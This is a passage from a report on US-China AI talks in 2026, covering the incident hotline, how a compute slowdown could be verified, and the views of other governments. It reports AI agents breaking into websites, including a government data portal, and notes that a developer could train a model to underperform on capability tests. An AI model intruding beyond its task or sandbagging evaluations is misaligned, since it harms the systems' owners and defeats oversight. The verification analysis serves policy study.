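It isn't clear whether the exchange due in November took place as a separate meeting. The Korea Times took it to mean the leaders' meeting at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi met on 19 November and discussed AI. If officials also held a session of the new dialogue, neither government seems to have announced it.

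Beijing's account of the Shenzhen meeting includes a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, which noted that Washington had not yet published its own. Xi asked for more coordination against AI's safety risks. Bessent went further, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

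If Beijing agrees with Bessent's version, this promise is much wider than the 2024 one, which covered only nuclear weapons. But in Xinhua's report, which Rediff also quotes, Xi says only that AI should remain under human control. Nobody has defined a "major" military action, so a navy that lets its ships shoot down incoming missiles automatically could claim to be keeping the promise.

The incident channel was still a plan when the leaders arrived in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who wanted to know whether the text defined an "incident" and who would be "at each end". A stolen model, a break-in carried out with AI and a market crash might all count. In early December there was no clear public sign that anyone had settled these questions or that the channel was working. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the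 upcoming G20 summit in Miami.

The competition over chips continued throughout. Washington announced its limits on renting chips to Chinese companies three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day. On 20 November Trump said the two countries could establish safeguards together, but also that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Cui Fan, a trade economist in Beijing, thought the United States wanted both countries to manage the risks while it kept its technological advantage. His reading seems right, and the position he describes is close to what Amodei asked for, except that it doesn't include a slowdown.

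### Why an incident channel was easier to accept

An incident channel doesn't require either country to train a weaker model or give up chips. It also needs very little verification, because the United States is no worse off if China never uses it. Under a slowdown, the United States may lose its lead if China secretly ignores the agreement.

Both governments also have a selfish reason to want the warnings. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI's agents broke into several websites in 2026, including an Australian government data portal. If American AI agents had got into a Chinese power grid in the same way, officials in Beijing would have had to decide within hours whether they were under attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by the newspaper, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such an intrusion wasn't deliberate. The United States and the Soviet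 Union set up their hotline in 1963 for a similar reason, though both continued to build missiles.

A channel between Washington and Beijing works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Governments also can't report incidents they don't know about. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the attack on Hugging Face three days after Hugging Face had made the intrusion public. If the victim had been Chinese, Beijing might well have called Washington before Washington knew that an American company was responsible. The channel would therefore be much more useful if companies had to detect incidents quickly and report them to their own governments. Amodei wants such a requirement, but American law mostly does not impose one.

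A false message is a harder problem, because a state that had deliberately attacked its rival could use the channel to blame a runaway agent. The rival would want evidence, such as the agent's logs, but those could reveal how an unreleased model works. Even this modest form of cooperation may eventually raise the question of inspection.

The US-China dialogue on testing may lead to partial cooperation. Bessent said in November that he expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The two governments could keep their models private and still share methods for testing whether a model will help someone build a biological weapon. But developers can also use a good test of hacking ability to see what to improve, so each side will probably withhold some tests.

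### What a verified slowdown would require

Verifying a slowdown would require a system for tracking where advanced chips are and what they are used for, and for checking developers' accounts of their training against the training they actually did. Parts of one exist, but no two rival governments have used such a system on each other.

Counting new chips is the most advanced part. Outside China, TSMC of Taiwan makes nearly all of the best ones. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and check later that it was where its owner claimed. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built optional software that estimates a chip's location from how long the chip takes to exchange signals with a server. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can't be more than about 1,000 kilometres from the server.

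This wouldn't find chips that smugglers had already hidden or that Huawei had made in China, so the inspectors would need access to Chinese factories too. The country under inspection may also see such software as a threat. Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia a few months earlier over suspected tracking functions in its H20 chip. The regulators would be more likely to accept a device that engineers from both countries had designed and examined.

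The largest data centres are easy to monitor, but smaller ones are harder. Epoch estimates the power of big American sites from satellite images and building permits. It put the training of Grok 4, released by Musk's company in 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. One of Nvidia's H100 chips performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, so training Grok 4 in 100 days would take roughly 145,000 of them and use around 200 megawatts, which is difficult to hide. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which would need fewer than 6,000 of the same chips for 100 days and about 8 megawatts, as much as plenty of ordinary data centres use.

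A ceiling near the present frontier would therefore be easier to police than the one campaigners proposed in 2023, but it would become harder to police every year. Epoch estimated in 2024 that better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after two years about 16,000 chips would be enough to do what now takes the 145,000. MIRI published a draft treaty in November 2025 that would require monitoring of every cluster with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s. That threshold is almost fifty times stricter than Washington's new limit on renting chips to Chinese companies, and it would cover many universities and small firms.

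Finding out what the chips inside a data centre are doing is harder. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, describes six fairly independent kinds of check. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. Anyone cheating would have to defeat several at once. But Baker and colleagues also say that much of the technology has yet to be built or tested against a determined opponent.

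Inspectors could check training itself by sampling. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that developers keep a record of each training run, including copies of the model saved along the way. An inspector would pick short stretches at random, repeat them and see whether the result matched the next saved copy. If a developer had faked 1 per cent of the stretches, an inspector who repeated 300 of them would have about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one fake (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

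Two things make this difficult. The inspector has to repeat the work without being able to steal the model, perhaps on a sealed computer that both countries trust. And the same calculation often gives slightly different results on two chips, which could hide cheating or make an honest developer look guilty. In November 2025, Adam Karvonen and colleagues published a way to deal with these differences when checking a finished model's answers, but checking how a model was trained is a different and larger problem.

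Pacing also needs an agreed measure of capability, especially if the limits apply to what models can do, as Amodei prefers, rather than to computing power. Under such an agreement with China, inspectors would have to test unreleased Chinese models, and Chinese inspectors would have to test Anthropic's. A developer could train its model to do badly on the tests so that it appeared to be under the limit. Anthropic has shown that a company can let outsiders in by admitting six METR employees, but they are Americans it chose, and it would be very unlikely to give Chinese officials the same access.

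### Governments outside the rivalry

Amodei wants democracies to coordinate first. Most of them have no frontier company to slow down, but their cooperation still matters. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, Japan supplies other essential equipment, and Malaysia and its neighbours host data centres that Chinese companies use. If these governments stopped cooperating, the chip controls in Amodei's plan would have gaps.

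Official responses to his plan from the European Commission and the British and Indian governments are hard to find. Their earlier statements and actions give some idea of their interests but don't show how they would vote on a slowdown.

Many governments have accepted in principle that the technology is dangerous. In November 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". None of the signatories, which included the United States, China and India, promised to slow development.

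The EU has gone furthest in legislating. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", and the developer must then assess the dangers and report serious incidents. The Act lets the Commission restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. These powers could support Amodei's common safety standards, and losing European customers would be expensive for American companies. But the Commission can't stop a company from training a model in California and using it there to build the next one, which is the step Amodei most wants to slow.

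Britain has put more effort into testing than into law. Its AI Security Institute examines frontier models, some of them before release, so it has the kind of staff that Amodei's evaluators would need. In 2024 the Labour government promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but two years later it had not introduced a bill to create them. In February 2025 Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, which China, India and the EU signed. The British government complained that the text gave too little practical detail on global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

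India's published policy leans against a slowdown. The country's AI governance guidelines, issued in November 2025, include the principle "innovation over restraint", which means officials should prefer responsible innovation to caution when other things are equal. But the guidelines concern AI inside India and came ten months before Amodei's essay. India could still accept limits on a few American and Chinese companies, especially if it got something in return.

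### Fear of exclusion

Governments outside the rivalry also fear losing access to AI. Fear of the technology leads a government to demand tests and limits wherever someone builds it, while fear of being left out leads it to demand chips, models and a say in the rules.

The US government has given its allies reason for the second fear. When the diffusion rule of January 2025 put limits on some EU members, two European commissioners publicly objected that Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The US order of June 2026 against foreign use of two Anthropic models applied to allies' citizens as well as Chinese ones. A French official reading Amodei's call for "democratic" coordination might wonder whether France would help write the rules or only have to follow them.

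Poorer countries have more cause to worry. A UN advisory body reported in 2024 that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, belonged to none of the seven major non-UN AI governance initiatives it examined. China has courted these governments, and more than 140 countries co-sponsored its 2024 General Assembly resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. After the September summit, Guo again asked for a central UN role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. That role would serve Beijing's interests, since Washington has fewer reliable votes in the General Assembly than in a group of democracies, but it would also give poorer countries the seat they want.

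The Trump administration opposes that route. In September 2025 its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to assert "centralized control" over AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the members of a new scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel reports on evidence and can't restrict anyone, so the vote is weak evidence about support for a slowdown.

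Altman and Amodei took their warning to the Security Council on 23 September 2026, the day Xi's visit to Washington began. The briefing let other governments hear the case directly from the companies, but it is not known to have led to any decision on pacing. The Council could order a slowdown only if neither the United States nor China vetoed it, an obstacle Baruch tried to remove in 1946. As with the essay, it is hard to find a clear official position on pacing from the Council's developing-country members.

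Older treaties suggest what those governments might ask for. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 promised countries without nuclear weapons access to peaceful nuclear technology if they agreed not to build bombs. India never joined, because it objected to permanently dividing countries into those that could have the bomb and those that could not. India and China also stayed out of the Montreal Protocol on CFCs until the early 1990s, joining after richer countries had set up a fund to help pay for substitutes. Most developing countries would lose little if frontier development slowed, since they aren't building frontier models. They would have more reason to support a slowdown if it came with cheap access to existing models, but Amodei's plan to keep the lead among democracies does little to reassure them.

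### How much distrust mattered

Hostile readings don't appear to have blocked cooperation, because the talks continued even when the accusations were worst. The first AI dialogue took place in the same month as the dispute over distillation and the attacks on Amodei's essay, and the pledge in Shenzhen came days after a new American chip rule. Officials in both countries evidently regard angry statements as a normal part of dealing with each other.

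Distrust narrowed what governments could agree on. A suspicious government can accept everything in the September texts without inspecting its rival. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thought Trump was more willing to approve the talks because he was confident in the American lead. If so, talks are easiest while Washington feels safely ahead, which is also when China has the least reason to accept a freeze.

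Distrust was probably not the main obstacle to a slowdown in 2026. If Washington and Beijing had both wanted to slow down and only doubted each other, they would have argued about inspectors, as Washington and Moscow did in 1946. Instead, Trump ruled out discussing a slowdown before the summit, and Chinese policy aims for a leap in capability. Neither government has publicly offered to slow down if the other allowed inspections. Better verification can't make a government want an agreement, though it would remove an excuse for refusing one and might persuade some undecided officials.

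Trade also explains much of the cooperation. The AI dialogue began in the trade negotiations, and its results came in a package with tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told NDTV that China needs to stop the "spiral of additional export controls". That need gives Beijing a reason to keep Trump friendly, whatever it thinks about runaway AI.

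This could make the talks fragile. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. China has broken off talks on shared dangers before over other disputes. It suspended climate talks with the United States in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and arms control talks in July 2024 over American weapons sales to the island.
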